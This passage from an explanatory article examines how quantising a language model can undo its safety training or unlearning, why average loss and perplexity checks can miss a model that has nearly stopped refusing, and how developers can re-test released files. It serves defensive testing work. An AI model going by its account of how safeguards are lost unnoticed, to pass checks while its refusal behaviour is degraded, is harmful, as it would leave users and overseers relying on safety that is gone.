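plus a term that stays bounded. Networks with a low λ have shorter descriptions, so one would expect them to tolerate coarser weights.

Urdshals and colleagues tested this on Pythia models with up to 6.9 billion weights. Pythia is a family of language models with published checkpoints from throughout training. They compressed each checkpoint until its loss rose by a set amount, then compared how far it could be compressed with its estimated local learning coefficient. Checkpoints with higher coefficients generally tolerated less compression. For quantisation, the number of bits needed rose almost linearly with the coefficient over much of training.

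This supports the theory's explanation of why some checkpoints are easier to quantise than others. The theory can't replace a test of a particular quantised model, because λ describes how the volume of the low-loss region shrinks, not how wide the region is. If the loss in the strip example were 10,000w₁², λ would still be ½, but the strip would be 100 times narrower and ordinary rounding could easily move the weights outside it. The theorem also assumes independent data and a model family that contains the true distribution. For large transformers the true λ is unknown, so the experiments compare compressibility with an estimate of it.

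### Why a small change in loss isn't enough

Even a perfect prediction of the change in loss wouldn't show whether the model is still safe, because the loss is an average over mostly ordinary text. Suppose one token in 100,000 starts a refusal, and quantisation reduces its probability from 99% to 1%. The loss on that token rises by ln 99 ≈ 4.6, but the average loss rises by only 0.00005. A developer who accepts any increase below 0.01 would approve a model that had almost stopped refusing.

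The low-loss region may also include the model before safety training. In Wee and colleagues' tests, Llama-3.1 had a perplexity of 6.14 before fine-tuning and 7.23 afterwards. Perplexity is the exponential of the average loss, so the model predicted ordinary text better before fine-tuning, when its safety score was lower. Rounding that undid part of the fine-tuning could therefore improve perplexity, which many developers use to check a quantised model.

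In the unlearning experiment, 4-bit quantisation restored the model's knowledge of the novels it was meant to forget, but it also raised the model's score on the material it was supposed to keep from 33.7 to 51.3. A developer who tested only the material to be kept would have concluded that quantisation had improved the model.

### The re-test

The developer should run the safety tests on the exact file that users will receive, after every conversion, and record a checksum so that others can confirm which file was tested. The record should also describe how the file was made, since Gao and Gao's 8-bit models scored 60.4% or 28.1% depending on the format they passed through. Some serving programs quantise activations or the cache of earlier results while they run, so the tests should use the same program and settings as the service.

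Comparing three versions on the same prompts helps to explain a failure.

| Version | What it shows |
|---|---|
| After safety training, before quantisation | The behaviour the developer intended |
| After safety training, in the released format | The behaviour users get |
| Before safety training, in the released format | Whether quantisation has made the safety-trained model behave like the original again |

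For unlearning, a model that never saw the data is a useful fourth version to compare, if one exists. The developer can also count how many weights differ between the two quantised versions. If none differ, the safety training has been lost completely. If a few differ, the developer can't tell from the count alone whether the training's effect survived.

The prompts should cover the behaviour that the safety training was meant to change, including borderline requests and, for unlearning, passages from the forgotten data. A general ability test shows whether quantisation has damaged the model overall. As with repeated tests, the results should list changes in both directions, because an uneven split is evidence that rounding shifts answers more one way than the other. Suppose that 25 answers change from refusal to compliance and five change the other way. If rounding were equally likely to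 flip an answer either way, a split at least this uneven would occur only about three times in 10,000.

A company that publishes its weights can't control how others quantise them, but it can test the most widely used 4-bit and 8-bit methods before release and publish the results for each. If a version fails, the company can try another quantiser, repeat the safety training with the loss computed on quantised weights, or release a more precise format. Each option produces a file with different weights, which needs the same tests.
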